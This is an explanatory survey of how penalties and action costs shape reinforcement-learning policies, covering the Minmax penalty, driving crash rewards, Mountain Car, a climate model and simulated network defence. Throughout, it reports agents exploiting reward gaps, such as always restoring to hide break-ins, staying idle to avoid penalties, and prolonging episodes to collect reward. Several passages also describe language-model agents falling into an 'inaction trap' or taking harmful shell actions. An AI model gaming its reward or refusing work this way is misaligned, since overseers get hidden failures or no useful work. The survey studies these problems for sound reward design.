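Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, consider tasks with chance outcomes, no discounting, and unsafe states that end the episode. They define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible, which may still be above zero. Their "Minmax penalty" is the reward the agent should receive on entering an unsafe state:

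(R_min − R_max) × D/C, or R_min if that is lower.

The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. Controllability, C, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. Each pair of policies has a largest difference, over all states, in the chance of a safe ending from that state, and C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

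The formula compares the gain from taking more risk with the expected penalty. By taking more risk, an agent can gain at most about (R_max − R_min) × D in ordinary rewards, and it raises the chance of disaster by at least C. The size of the penalty times C must therefore be at least as large as that maximum gain. If the safer policy cuts the chance of disaster by only 0.1, the penalty must be ten times as large as when it prevents an otherwise certain disaster.

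Their chain-walk example has four states. From the start, one action leads to a middle state on the way to the goal, and the other leads to an unsafe state. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the episode ends. When the actions work reliably, the agent can reach the goal in two steps, for a return of −2, or enter the unsafe state in one. If entering the unsafe state gives only −1, the best policy is to go straight there. The best policy avoids it once its reward is below −2. The formula gives the same threshold, with R_min = −1, R_max = 0, D = 2 and C = 1.

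Making the actions less reliable lowers controllability, which reaches zero when both actions are equally likely to end safely. At that point no penalty can help, because the agent's choice no longer affects the danger.

Taken literally, the definition of controllability gives zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, as when a grid has two safe routes to the goal. The formula makes sense only if C is the smallest difference among policies that do differ in safety. The paper also states that any penalty smaller than the Minmax value makes the optimal policy unsafe, but in its own chain-walk experiment with nearly random actions, a smaller penalty that left out the diameter still produced safe policies. The Minmax penalty is therefore best read as sufficient but not always necessary.

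Calculating C and D requires knowing how every policy behaves, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. The estimate starts at zero and grows with the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has assigned to any state. The estimate leaves out controllability, but accidents in a random environment lower the agent's value estimates, which makes the penalty larger.

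In one experiment, agents trained with fixed penalties between 0 and 5 on a grid with one lava square, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Agents ended in the lava when the penalty was small and took longer to learn when it was large. A penalty that the agent estimated for itself balanced safety and learning speed well. In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and a collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. With standard training, the robot collected reward quickly but often crashed. With the estimated penalty, it crashed far less often but earned less reward. The method treats all unsafe states as equally bad, which makes the agent very cautious.

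### Does a larger penalty do any harm?

In theory, an oversized penalty does no harm in one class of problems. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic systems in which the agent can avoid failure forever from any reasonable starting point. It proves that some finite penalty makes the optimal policy both safe and as good as any safe policy can be, and that any larger penalty does too. An optimal agent then never fails, so it never incurs the penalty, however large it is.

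The size of a penalty matters when even a good policy sometimes incurs it, because a large enough penalty can make avoiding the task the best policy. A defender who follows the alarm is still compromised on one step in eleven, so a large enough penalty for compromise makes constant restoring the better policy. Similarly, a car that leaves its parking space always has some chance of crashing, so the crash penalty can be so large that the best policy is to stay parked.

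Large penalties also make learning harder, even when they leave the best policy unchanged. Massiani and colleagues warn that large penalties can discourage exploration and cause numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Thomas and colleagues trained simulated robots to run without falling over or landing on their heads. With a larger penalty C, the robots had fewer accidents during training but took longer to earn high rewards.

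A large penalty can work worse than no penalty. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) reports this result for a team of simulated data collectors that had to gather all the data and then move to assigned final positions. The researchers trained the agents with the PPO algorithm 30 times under each of three schemes. With a large penalty for failing to finish correctly, the agents needed about 106 steps on average, and results varied widely between runs. With no such penalty they needed about 28. With a Lagrangian penalty, whose weight adjusts during training to how badly the agents miss the requirement, they needed about 18. Because the comparison covers only one task and one large value, it can't show at what size a penalty starts to do harm.

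The lower limit is also hard to know in advance. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) describes a method that turns a constraint into a penalty. The method is exact only if the penalty's weight exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the best return would improve if the constraint were slightly looser. The designer usually learns the multiplier's value only by solving the problem, and a weight far above it can make training unstable.

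### How many crashes is a trip worth?

If a task has a natural way to do nothing, a designer can check a penalty without knowing the optimal policy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares a successful drive that reaches its destination, a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and an idle trajectory in which the car stays parked. Almost anyone would rank success above idling, and idling above a drive that is certain to crash.

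The review covered 19 published papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. Nine of those ten gave enough information to estimate the return of each trajectory. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. The table shows six of the nine.

| Driving task | Crash | Idle | Success | Break-even distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
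| Town driving, first CARLA task | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None: crash beats idling |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 | None: crash beats idling |
| Highway with overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 | None: crash beats idling |
| Town driving with planned manoeuvres | 175 | −3,711 | 550 | None: crash beats idling |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |

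In the first CARLA task, named after a widely used driving simulator, each metre of progress added 1 to the reward and a collision with maximum damage subtracted 0.00002. Half a kilometre of driving therefore outweighed any crash. In the task with planned manoeuvres, a crash subtracted 50, but a parked car lost far more for failing to match the desired speed. In that task, the designer could make crashing worse than parking either by reducing the penalty for standing still or by raising the penalty for crashing.

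For reward functions that do rank idling above a crash, the next step is to ask how much risk they accept. Knox and colleagues find the probability p of success at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the return of a trajectory. For every crash, the car then completes p/(1 − p) successful trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash. Its distance per crash is therefore (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of a trip.

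Suppose a successful 10 km trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash trajectory earns −95. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, driving and parking have the same expected return when 0 = 10p − 95(1 − p), so p = 95/105, or about 0.905. At that rate, the car averages 9.5 successful trips per crash, which cover 95 km. Adding the 5 km of the failed trip gives one crash per 100 km, so this reward function favours driving over parking for any car that crashes less often.

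The strictest of the nine reward functions broke even at one crash per 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71 for this reward function, but its reward formula gives about −2,342, which matches the published distance.)

The exact distances depend on assumptions about speed, trip length and the time limit, which Knox and colleagues had to fill in for several papers. But a factor of 2,000 is large enough to allow for sizeable errors in these assumptions. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The comparison covers only the reward functions, and the trained cars may have driven better or worse than their rewards required.

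### Starting with a lenient penalty

One reason to keep crash penalties low is that a high penalty can stop a car from learning to drive. In the 10 km example, a crash return of −95 makes driving better than staying parked if the car crashes less than once per 100 km. To lower that limit to one crash per 100,000 km, the crash return would have to be −99,995, about ten thousand times the size of the reward for a successful trip. A car that is just learning to drive crashes far more often than that, so it would correctly learn to stay parked. It would then collect no driving experience and never improve.

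Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can give the car a good starting policy, or begin with a low weight on collisions and raise it as the car improves. They regard the low weight as a temporary aid to learning. The true reward function stays fixed, and the weight must reach its true value before training ends.

In the example, a learner that crashes once per 50 km completes 4.5 successful trips per crash and earns 45 from them. If the crash return is −30, driving earns 15 more than parking per crash. If it is −95, driving earns 50 less. The schedule can therefore start at −30 and move to −95 once the car covers more than 100 km per crash. Moving earlier would make parking the better choice again. Ending the schedule too soon would train the car to accept more crashes than its designer wants.

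Knox and colleagues propose this schedule without testing it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues provide some indirect support, since their agent estimates its own penalty, which also starts at zero and grows with experience. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* likewise mentions researchers who handle the instability of large penalties with curriculum learning, which trains an agent on progressively harder versions of a task.

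Increasing the penalty gradually doesn't help if the agent gets no reward for completing the task. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents on administrative and customer-service tasks with rules such as checking a precondition before acting. When the agents received only penalties for breaking the rules, their success rate fell to zero in every training run. Li and Shi call this the "inaction trap", because doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid violations.

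The trap disappeared when Li and Shi combined the penalties with a reward for completing the task. In a test with real shell commands, agents trained this way made 0.66 harmful actions per episode, compared with 3.71 for agents rewarded only for the outcome. They also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so the drop in harm didn't come simply from doing less. Both groups completed only about one task in ten, so the test is better evidence about harm than about skill.

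Li and Shi advise designers to penalise specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, since an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. But a penalty for lack of progress can work if the agent can't escape it by doing nothing. In the prosthetic-leg competition, a larger penalty for not moving got the simulated human walking, because time kept running and a figure that stood still kept being penalised.

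### Finding the smallest sufficient change

Some researchers treat choosing rewards as an optimisation problem. In formal reward design, the designer starts from an existing reward function and looks for the smallest change that makes an acceptable policy the best by a chosen margin.

The margin matters because a penalty set exactly at its break-even value can easily fail. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, study a designer who adds rewards to an environment to steer someone else's decisions, such as a network defender who lures an attacker towards decoy machines. The plan can fail if the other party has two equally good policies and chooses the one the designer didn't want, values the rewards slightly differently than the designer assumed, or optimises imperfectly. A restore cost of exactly 0.2 in the one-machine example is vulnerable to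 all three problems, since a tiny error could make constant restoring look better than following the alarm. Wu and colleagues prove that a robust solution exists if the designer can reach the best result without spending the whole budget for added rewards.

However, it is often impossible for one policy to beat every other by a margin. For example, a defender who follows the alarm and also restores after 50 silent steps earns almost the same return as one who only follows the alarm. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by letting the designer list acceptable actions for each state. Every policy scoring within ε of the best must then use only acceptable actions in the states it visits. The objective balances the size of the change to the reward against how well the resulting policy performs under the original reward.

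When actions affect only the immediate reward and not the next state, Banihashem and colleagues can directly calculate the smallest change to the rewards that achieves the designer's goal. Suppose a forbidden action earns 10, the acceptable one earns 4, and the designer wants the acceptable action to win by 1. A penalty alone has to cut the forbidden action's reward by 7, to 3. The smallest change cuts it by 3.5, to 6.5, and raises the acceptable action's reward by 3.5, to 7.5. They measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each reward, which gives 4.95 for the mixed change and 7 for the penalty alone. By this measure, penalising the forbidden action and rewarding the acceptable one is a smaller change than doing only one of them.

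Banihashem and colleagues prove that when actions also affect later states, it is NP-hard even to approximate the smallest change to the reward, so an efficient method that always comes close is unlikely to exist. They instead use a local search that starts from the best acceptable policy and looks for others that need smaller changes.

One of their tests shows why a designer can't aim only for the smallest change to the reward. An agent had to reach a goal near a cliff without stepping on the edge. The local search chose a reward that led the agent along a longer, safe route. A simpler method compared the most value each policy gave up in any single state, and chose the policy with the smallest such loss as a rough guide to which one needed the least change in reward. The resulting reward made the agent move back and forth between the starting square and the one below it, so it avoided the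 edge but never reached the goal.

A small change to the reward may also give a learner little guidance. Methods that minimise the change make the intended policy optimal, but *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) notes that their effect on how quickly an agent finds that policy is an open question. One of Devidze's methods recomputes the rewards during training to suit the learner's current policy. This applies the idea behind a rising crash penalty to the whole reward function, but it needs an expert who already knows a good policy for the task.

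## What happens when every action carries a cost?

The restore cost c in the one-machine example is fixed and applies to a single action. Designers also impose costs on time or effort, or scale down the reward whenever the agent acts. A cost can remove a shortcut that relies on constant action, but it can also teach the agent to do nothing.

### Four kinds of charge

A flat step penalty is the same whatever the agent does. *What I Learnt Building RL Environments with OpenEnv* (Dhyaneesh DS, 2026) describes a simulated network environment with a penalty of 0.01 per step. Without the penalty, an agent that scanned every part of the network would outscore one that reasoned from what it had already found. The penalty works if the more efficient agent finishes sooner. If episodes have a fixed length, it lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so it can't discourage constant restoring.

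An action cost, such as c, applies only when the agent takes that action. The designer can set a different value for each action.

Some penalties grow with the size of a movement. In the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a standard test task, the agent pushes a car with a force a between −1 and 1 and loses 0.1 × a² of reward at each step. Two half-strength pushes lose half as much reward as one full-strength push, so the penalty favours gentle movement. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Mountaincarcontinuous* has separate penalties for time (1 for each step) and fuel (a²).

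A multiplier cuts the step's reward by a fixed fraction when the agent acts, which works only if the reward is positive. In the one-machine example, a step with a restore ends with a clean machine and a reward of 0, so halving the reward would not penalize the restore. If the designer gives 2 for each clean step and 0 for each compromised one, halving the reward on every restore has exactly the same effect as c = 1.

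### Standing still in the valley

In Mountain Car, the car starts in a valley and receives a reward of 100 for reaching the top of a hill. Its engine is weaker than gravity on the steep part of the slope, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The car receives no penalty for standing still and a total penalty of 100 for a thousand steps at full force.

An agent that pushes with a random force at each step loses about 0.033 per step on average, or 33 over a thousand steps. Over episodes of that length, random pushing beats standing still only if it reaches the goal about a third of the time. Until the agent has found the goal, it can learn only that weaker pushes lose less. *GEP-PG* (2018) calls this a deceptive reward signal. The return falls as the agent pushes harder, then jumps once the pushes are strong enough to reach the goal.

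Standing still is a local optimum here that learners fail to leave, even though climbing is better. At γ = 0.99, climbing at full force is worth more than standing still if it takes fewer than about 240 steps, and a car that pushes in time with its own swing needs far fewer. In *PC-PG* (2020), the PPO algorithm quickly learned to do nothing and never recovered. With an added bonus for unfamiliar states, PPO solved the task in some runs but not others. The paper's method, which builds a set of policies that together cover the states reached so far, found a good policy in every run.

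More randomness doesn't necessarily help. In *MAP Propagation Algorithm* (2020), a standard learner that missed the goal in the first several episodes got stuck, and neither noisier actions nor a bonus for varied actions helped, probably because independent random pushes mostly cancel out. One full swing near the bottom of the valley takes about 70 steps, so the agent has to push the same way for dozens of steps at a time. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) notes that persistent random actions can reach the goal, so reaching it once doesn't show that an agent explores well.

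A fixed penalty per time step wouldn't solve the problem either, because until the car reaches the goal, it receives that penalty whether it pushes or stands still, and pushing adds a further penalty. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) instead uses shaping rewards for pushing in the direction the car is already moving. These rewards teach the agent to build momentum, whereas a potential based only on distance to the goal could discourage the backward swing it needs.

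### Halving the reward for each intervention

Wolf (2022), in *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a simple model of the world's climate and economy. Each simulated year, the agent could halve economic growth, make renewable energy cheaper, do both, or do neither. It had to reach a future without fossil fuels while keeping carbon from rising too high and economic output from falling too low.

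The original reward grew with the distance from those two limits, and interventions were free. The agents kept intervening late in the episode, and Wolf suspects they were slowing growth to stay in the environment longer and collect more reward. Wolf then halved the reward in any year with one intervention and quartered it in any year with both. A separate experiment used a sparse reward of 1 for reaching the fossil-free future, −1 for crossing a limit and 0 otherwise.

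The table shows the share of training episodes that reached the fossil-free future, averaged over three runs. DQN is a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and A2C is a simpler relative of PPO.

| Learner | Free interventions | Reward halved per intervention | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 59% | 49% | 43% |
| DQN with extensions | 65% | 57% | 24% |
| A2C | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO | 60% | 0% | 2% |

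With the multiplier, both DQN agents learned to intervene sparingly. They used the two measures together at first, then only cheaper renewables, and finally neither. A2C and PPO learned never to intervene, even though PPO had earned the highest average reward when interventions carried no penalty.

The charge was the same for all four learners, so it wasn't too large for the task. Wolf attributes the inaction to too little exploration. The learners' settings may also have contributed, because Wolf had tuned them only for the original reward.

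A multiplier also makes the penalty for an action grow as the situation improves. In this model, the reward is several times larger near the fossil-free future than at the start, so an early intervention loses much less reward than a late one. This suits problems where early action matters most, but it would be a poor fit for those where the agent has to protect a good situation.

### Two simulated networks

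Network defence provides more detailed evidence, because researchers have counted how often trained defenders use each costly action. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) uses CAGE 2, an environment from a public competition. Its network has user machines, enterprise servers and an operational section with one critical server. Firewalls separate the three parts, so an attacker who starts on a user machine must pass through the enterprise servers to reach the critical server.

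The defender can monitor the network, analyse a host, set up a decoy service, or remove an attacker who hasn't yet gained administrator access. It can also restore a host to its original state. In principle this always removes an attacker, even one with administrator access, but it disrupts users and can occasionally fail. Each combination of action and target is a separate choice, for a total of 145. Of the two scripted attackers, B-line knows the layout and heads almost straight for the critical server, while Meander explores each part of the network first.

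Yawning Titan is more abstract and treats the network as a graph of connected nodes. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) arranged the nodes in a line with a fixed entry point. The attacker attacked on 90 per cent of steps, and every attack succeeded. The defender could scan the network or restore a node, and in a second version it could also place a decoy.

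The table lists the main charges in both environments, along with the simplified charges that Bates and colleagues used in their Yawning Titan experiments.

| Event | CAGE 2 | Yawning Titan, published reward | Yawning Titan, simplified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a host | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Adding a decoy | 0 | −8 | −0.25 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Each compromised host, per step | −0.1 or −1 | −1, if over 30% are compromised | −1 |
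| Disruption of the critical server | −10 | None | None |

These numbers determine how much each event counts relative to the others. In CAGE 2, one restore carries the same penalty as leaving a user machine compromised for ten steps. Based on those penalties alone, restoring the machine is worthwhile only if it then stays clean for more than ten steps. But the attacker needs user machines to reach the servers, and the penalty of 0.1 per step for a compromised user machine doesn't reflect that.

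The table omits some terms of Yawning Titan's published reward, but the terms it lists can favour inaction. In a ten-node network, a defender that ignores three compromised nodes earns 0.5 per step, while restoring one of them subtracts 1 from the reward.

### Break-ins that the reward misses

In each step, both environments normally let the attacker move first, then the defender, and then calculate the reward. If the attacker compromises a host and the defender restores it within the same step, the host counts as clean. The reward is therefore the same whether the attacker never enters the network or enters it at every step.

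Bates and colleagues therefore introduced a ground-truth score, where lower is better. It counts the compromised nodes both during and at the end of each step and takes the larger number. If three nodes are compromised during a step and the defender restores one, the score is 3, although the reward reflects only 2.

In the one-machine example, a defender who always restores the machine never leaves it compromised at the end of a step, but the attacker still gets in on one step in ten. If the defender follows the alarm instead, the machine is compromised at the end of one step in eleven and at some point during two steps in eleven. Counting compromises at any point in a step therefore raises the score for constant restoring from 0 to 0.10, which is still better than the 0.18 for following the alarm.

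The gap is larger in Yawning Titan, where the attacker is more active. When the attacker moves first, the best possible score is 0.9, because the attacker compromises a node on nine steps in ten whatever the defender does. Yet a defender who restores the node every time still earns a perfect 100 over 100 steps if the reward is 1 for each step that ends with no node compromised.

The score counts compromised nodes but not the actions the defender took to clean them, so it reveals the break-ins that constant restoring conceals but not the disruption to users. It also needs information from inside the simulator that a real defender wouldn't have, so Bates and colleagues recommend it for evaluation and reward design.

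### Five rewards for the same defence

Bates and colleagues used the score to compare five reward functions in Yawning Titan:

- **Clean bonus:** +1 if no node is compromised.
- **Total-loss penalty:** −1 if every node is compromised.
- **Both:** +1 if no node is compromised and −1 if every node is.
- **Per-node penalty:** −1 for each compromised node.
- **Per-node penalty with action charges:** the same penalty plus the simplified charges for restoring, placing decoys and doing nothing.

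The first three are sparse in the researchers' sense, because they respond to only one or two network conditions. The last two are dense, because they give feedback for each compromised node.

They trained agents on networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 nodes, with the attacker going first, the defender going first, or a random turn order. For each combination, they ran training 25 times and tested each agent over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The table shows average ground-truth scores for PPO agents that could place decoys.

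| Reward | 2 nodes | 5 nodes | 10 nodes | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bonus | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1.87 | 9.75 | 2.69 |
| Total-loss penalty | 1.19 | 3.59 | 7.47 | 12.43 | 26.76 | 10.29 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 6.58 | 2.00 |
| Per-node penalty | 0.98 | 1.28 | 3.21 | 8.19 | 17.78 | 6.29 |
| Per-node penalty with action charges | 0.85 | 1.65 (inferred) | 4.03 | 8.46 | 16.06 | 6.21 |

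The paper prints 8.73 for the inferred entry, which is impossible in a network of five nodes. The value consistent with the printed average of 6.21 is 1.65.

The clean bonus and the combined reward, both sparse, produced the best scores on average, and their advantage grew with the number of nodes in the network. With 50 nodes and the attacker moving first, all 25 training runs under each of these rewards reached the best possible score of 0.9, while no run under the two per-node rewards did. DQN agents also scored best under the two sparse rewards.

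In a ten-node network, Bates and colleagues replaced the clean bonus with 0 for a clean step and −1 otherwise. With a fixed turn order, the agents did about as well or better, so the bonus's positive sign was not the main reason it worked. Similarly, giving +1 for each clean node produced results close to those from subtracting 1 for each compromised node. Adding a constant to every reward could still disrupt PPO, because large errors in its value estimates also restricted its policy updates. The constant made much less difference after the researchers separated the value and policy updates.

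The two per-node rewards differ only in their action charges, so comparing them gives the cleanest test of those charges. Their average scores were almost the same, at 6.29 and 6.21, so the charges hardly changed how well the agents protected the network. The charges did reduce restores, from 88 to 81 per 100 steps when the attacker moved first and from 60 to 41 when the defender did. Agents replaced most of the dropped restores with decoys, which carried half the charge.

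### Did sparse rewards make agents act sparingly?

Bates and colleagues report that agents trained with sparse rewards can learn to use costly actions sparingly even when the rewards don't penalize those actions. Their evidence comes from agents facing the B-line attacker in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 with some bugs fixed. The sparse rewards were slightly different here, since the bonus also required the attacker to still be in the user section, and the penalty applied when the attacker disrupted the critical server. The table shows average actions per 100 steps.

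| Action | Clean bonus | Both | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a user machine | 62.9 | 62.9 | 16.3 |
| Restore an enterprise server | 3.0 | 5.2 | 57.4 |
| Restore the critical server | 0.4 | 7.2 | 11.9 |
| All restores | 66.3 | 75.2 | 85.6 |
| All removals | 15.4 | 10.6 | 3.3 |
| All decoys | 7.5 | 7.2 | 5.7 |

The agents with sparse rewards restored less often and concentrated on user machines, which stopped the attacker earlier. But they still restored on at least two-thirds of steps, and they made up much of the difference by removing attackers instead. Counting restores, removals and decoys together, the clean-bonus agents intervened on 89% of steps and the standard-reward agents on 95%.

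The standard reward can also produce better policies than it did here. MiniCAGE agents trained on it lost 0.99 per step by the CAGE 2 score, and about 0.86 of that was the charge for restoring, which they did on about 86 steps in 100. In the 2023 study, an agent trained on the same charges lost only 16 over 100 steps against B-line, so it can't have restored more than 16 times. That agent used a fixed rule for choosing decoys and trained for longer on a different version of the simulator, but its result shows that the standard reward allows a much better policy than the MiniCAGE agents found.

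In Yawning Titan, the claim depends on the turn order and on which actions count as costly. The table gives restores and decoys per 100 steps, averaged over all network sizes.

| Turn order | Clean bonus | Both | Per-node penalty | With action charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first: restores / decoys | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 88 / 12 | 81 / 19 |
| Defender first: restores / decoys | 1 / 99 | 33 / 67 | 60 / 40 | 41 / 58 |
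| Random: restores / decoys | 59 / 41 | 74 / 26 | 89 / 11 | 81 / 18 |

When the attacker moved first, the best-scoring agents restored at every step. The attacker always entered at the same node, so the agents were probably restoring that node over and over, a constant-action policy. When the defender moved first, clean-bonus agents hardly ever restored and instead placed a decoy, which was also free, on 99% of steps.

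Both policies are optimal or nearly optimal when the reward doesn't penalize actions. Whether they are degenerate depends on harm that the reward leaves out, as it does for always restoring at c = 0.

### When sparse rewards fail

An agent can't learn from a sparse reward it rarely receives, which is why the total-loss penalty did badly. Even a mediocre defender seldom loses every node, and as it improves, the penalty disappears, so the defender has nothing left to learn from.

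The clean bonus works best when the agent often sees a clean network. Every episode starts with one, so the agent begins close to its goal. But if the defender moves first and has no decoys, the attacker usually compromises a node before the step ends. In a 50-node network under these conditions, agents scored 12.7 with the clean bonus and 14.3 with the combined reward, compared with 8.3 and 8.8 for the two per-node rewards (lower is better). The sparse rewards still produced the only optimal agents, in two and three of the 25 runs, so they either worked very well or gave most agents little to learn from.

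Random turn order caused a similar problem. With 50 nodes and decoys, the combined reward produced an average score of 18.0, although its best run scored 0.94. A designer who can train many agents and test them all might still use this reward, but one who can train only a single agent should prefer a more reliable reward.

Sparse rewards can work poorly when the goal is far from the starting point. With Wolf's sparse climate reward, agents had to get through many simulated years before receiving any reward, and three of the four learners reached the goal in less than a quarter of episodes. Bates and colleagues note this limitation and don't recommend sparse rewards for every task.

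A sparse reward can also fail to distinguish between more and less serious failures. In MiniCAGE, clean-bonus agents had the best average score, 1.29 against 1.41 under the standard reward (lower is better), and kept attackers from gaining administrator access to most enterprise servers. However, attackers disrupted the critical server 0.28 times per episode under the clean bonus, 0.03 times under the standard reward and 2.56 times under the combined reward. In their worst 5 per cent of results, clean-bonus agents averaged 3.11 compromised hosts per step, against 2.02 under the standard reward.

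Bates and colleagues consider the clean-bonus policy better aligned with security because it keeps most intrusions on low-value machines, but a factory that depends on its critical server might reasonably prefer the standard policy.

### Changing the size of the charges

In their 2023 study, Bates and colleagues tested whether the size of penalties matters in CAGE 2. They started with the competition's winning agent, trained it 15 times for each version of the reward, and always evaluated it with the original penalties. The table shows average scores over 100 steps, where scores closer to zero are better.

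| Training penalties | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Only penalties of 1 or more multiplied by 10 | −15.7 | −42.2 |

Dividing every penalty by ten doesn't change which policy is best, because all returns shrink by the same factor. The agents still did far worse against Meander, so the difference must come from how they learned. The researchers suggest that very small penalties gave too weak a signal.

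The last version did change the relative sizes of the penalties. The penalty for a restore now equaled the penalty for 100 steps with a compromised user machine, instead of ten. This might have discouraged agents from restoring user machines, but the similar failure with smaller penalties shows that agents can score poorly even when the relative sizes stay the same. Neither problem appeared against B-line, so a designer who tested against only that attacker would have missed both.

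Bates and colleagues also tried adding a reward of 1 on every step without a penalty. This doubles the effective penalty for restoring on a step with no other penalties, because the defender also loses the bonus. The agent scored −15.8 against B-line and −17.2 against Meander, close to the original scores, so the restore penalty did not need fine tuning, at least within this range.

Some designers penalize inaction instead. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write rewards for a defender that could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The original reward function gave a penalty of 20 for placing a decoy and none for doing nothing. One new version gave a penalty of 5 for doing nothing and a reward of 20 for placing a decoy, and another gave a penalty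 of 5 for each. All but one of the new penalties and rewards also had a smaller recurring amount.

Rewarding decoys didn't give the best protection against either attacker. The researchers measured how many steps 95 per cent of episodes lasted before the attacker first did serious damage. Against an attacker whose actions carried large immediate penalties, the figures were 10 steps with the original reward, 12 when decoys earned a reward and 15 when waiting and decoys had the same action cost. Against the original attacker, the original reward did best, with 15 steps compared with 11 for each alternative. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so it depends on the two or three worst ones.

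A designer can also leave the action penalties unchanged and help the agent learn to act under them. Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ask the Expert* that simple agents in CAGE 2 may either hesitate while an attacker spreads or disrupt services blindly. During training, they ask a language model which action suits a newly compromised host, then give the agent a bonus of at most 0.01 for choosing it. The maximum bonus is a hundredth of the restore penalty, so it barely changes the net penalty for acting.

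Agents trained this way lost 17.9 points per episode against B-line, compared with 21.5 for ordinary PPO, and 28.6 against Meander, compared with 30.4. Both improvements are modest, but small hints may help without making restoring attractive in itself.

### What practitioners recommend

In November 2025, 25 specialists from universities, companies and government attended a workshop on building these environments. In the resulting guidelines, Hicks and colleagues advise designers to justify every reward and avoid elaborate combinations of penalties. They recommend sparse rewards that the agent can realistically reach, and suggest starting with small networks and moving to larger ones if learning is difficult. This advice draws on the studies by Bates and colleagues, and the two groups share authors, so it doesn't independently confirm the results of those studies.

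The guidelines also recommend recording which hosts the attacker reaches and which actions the defender takes, and checking how results change with turn order. Real actions take different amounts of time, which a per-step penalty doesn't capture.

The most useful recommendation for preventing constant restoring is to simulate ordinary users. If restoring a server interrupts their work, the environment can measure the lost service directly, so the designer doesn't have to guess how often an interruption matters. The designer still has to decide how much lost service is acceptable to keep an attacker out.

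## What changes when the cost arrives later?

Most of the costs discussed so far arrive on the step where the agent acts. In real systems they often arrive later. A server stays offline while an operator restores it, a motor wears out over months, and a spare part used today is unavailable next week. Designers delay costs to reproduce these effects, so the agent must learn to look ahead. But a delayed cost can shrink through discounting, arrive after the episode ends, or reach the agent with no sign of which action caused it.

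### Three forms of delay

In the simplest case, the environment deducts an action's cost a fixed number of steps after the action. The defender in the one-machine example might restore the machine at step 5 and lose 1 point of reward at step 25.

An action can also occupy several steps, during which the agent can do nothing else. This deters constant restoring only if the reward penalizes the lost time. Suppose a restore takes five steps and the attacker can't break in while it runs. If the reward ignores downtime, a defender who always restores loses nothing. If each offline step has a cost of s, always restoring has a cost of s per step. A defender who follows the alarm goes through a cycle that averages 15 steps, including one compromised step and five offline ones. The average cost is then (2 + 5s)/15 per step, so following the alarm is better when s is above 0.2.

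The third form is a resource that runs down. Suppose the defender has 20 free restores in a 100-step episode. Always restoring uses them up in 20 steps and leaves the machine exposed for the other 80, with an average total cost of 142. Following the alarm uses about nine restores, with a total cost of about 18. The limit therefore makes constant restoring a bad policy even though each restore is free. Unused restores are worthless when the episode ends, so the best defender will use them in the last few steps.

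*OpenEnv · AgentX OpenEnv Track* (2026) applies the same idea to a language model that answers a series of questions from one shared budget of tokens, the units of text it produces. The model can save 400 tokens on the first question and use them on the fourth.

### How discounting shrinks a late cost

At γ = 0.9, a restore cost of 1 that arrives 20 steps later is discounted to 0.12. That is below the break-even value of 0.2, so always restoring once again beats following the alarm. At γ = 0.99, the same cost is discounted to 0.82, and following the alarm is still better. Discounting also lowers the break-even value slightly.

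| Discount factor | Weight of a cost of 1 after 20 steps | Break-even cost | Longest delay at which following the alarm beats always restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.183 | 16 steps |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.191 | 32 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.198 | 161 steps |

When γ = 0.9 and the delay is 20 steps, a third policy does slightly better than always restoring. It waits if the first step after a restore is silent. With a delay of 22 steps or more, no policy beats always restoring.

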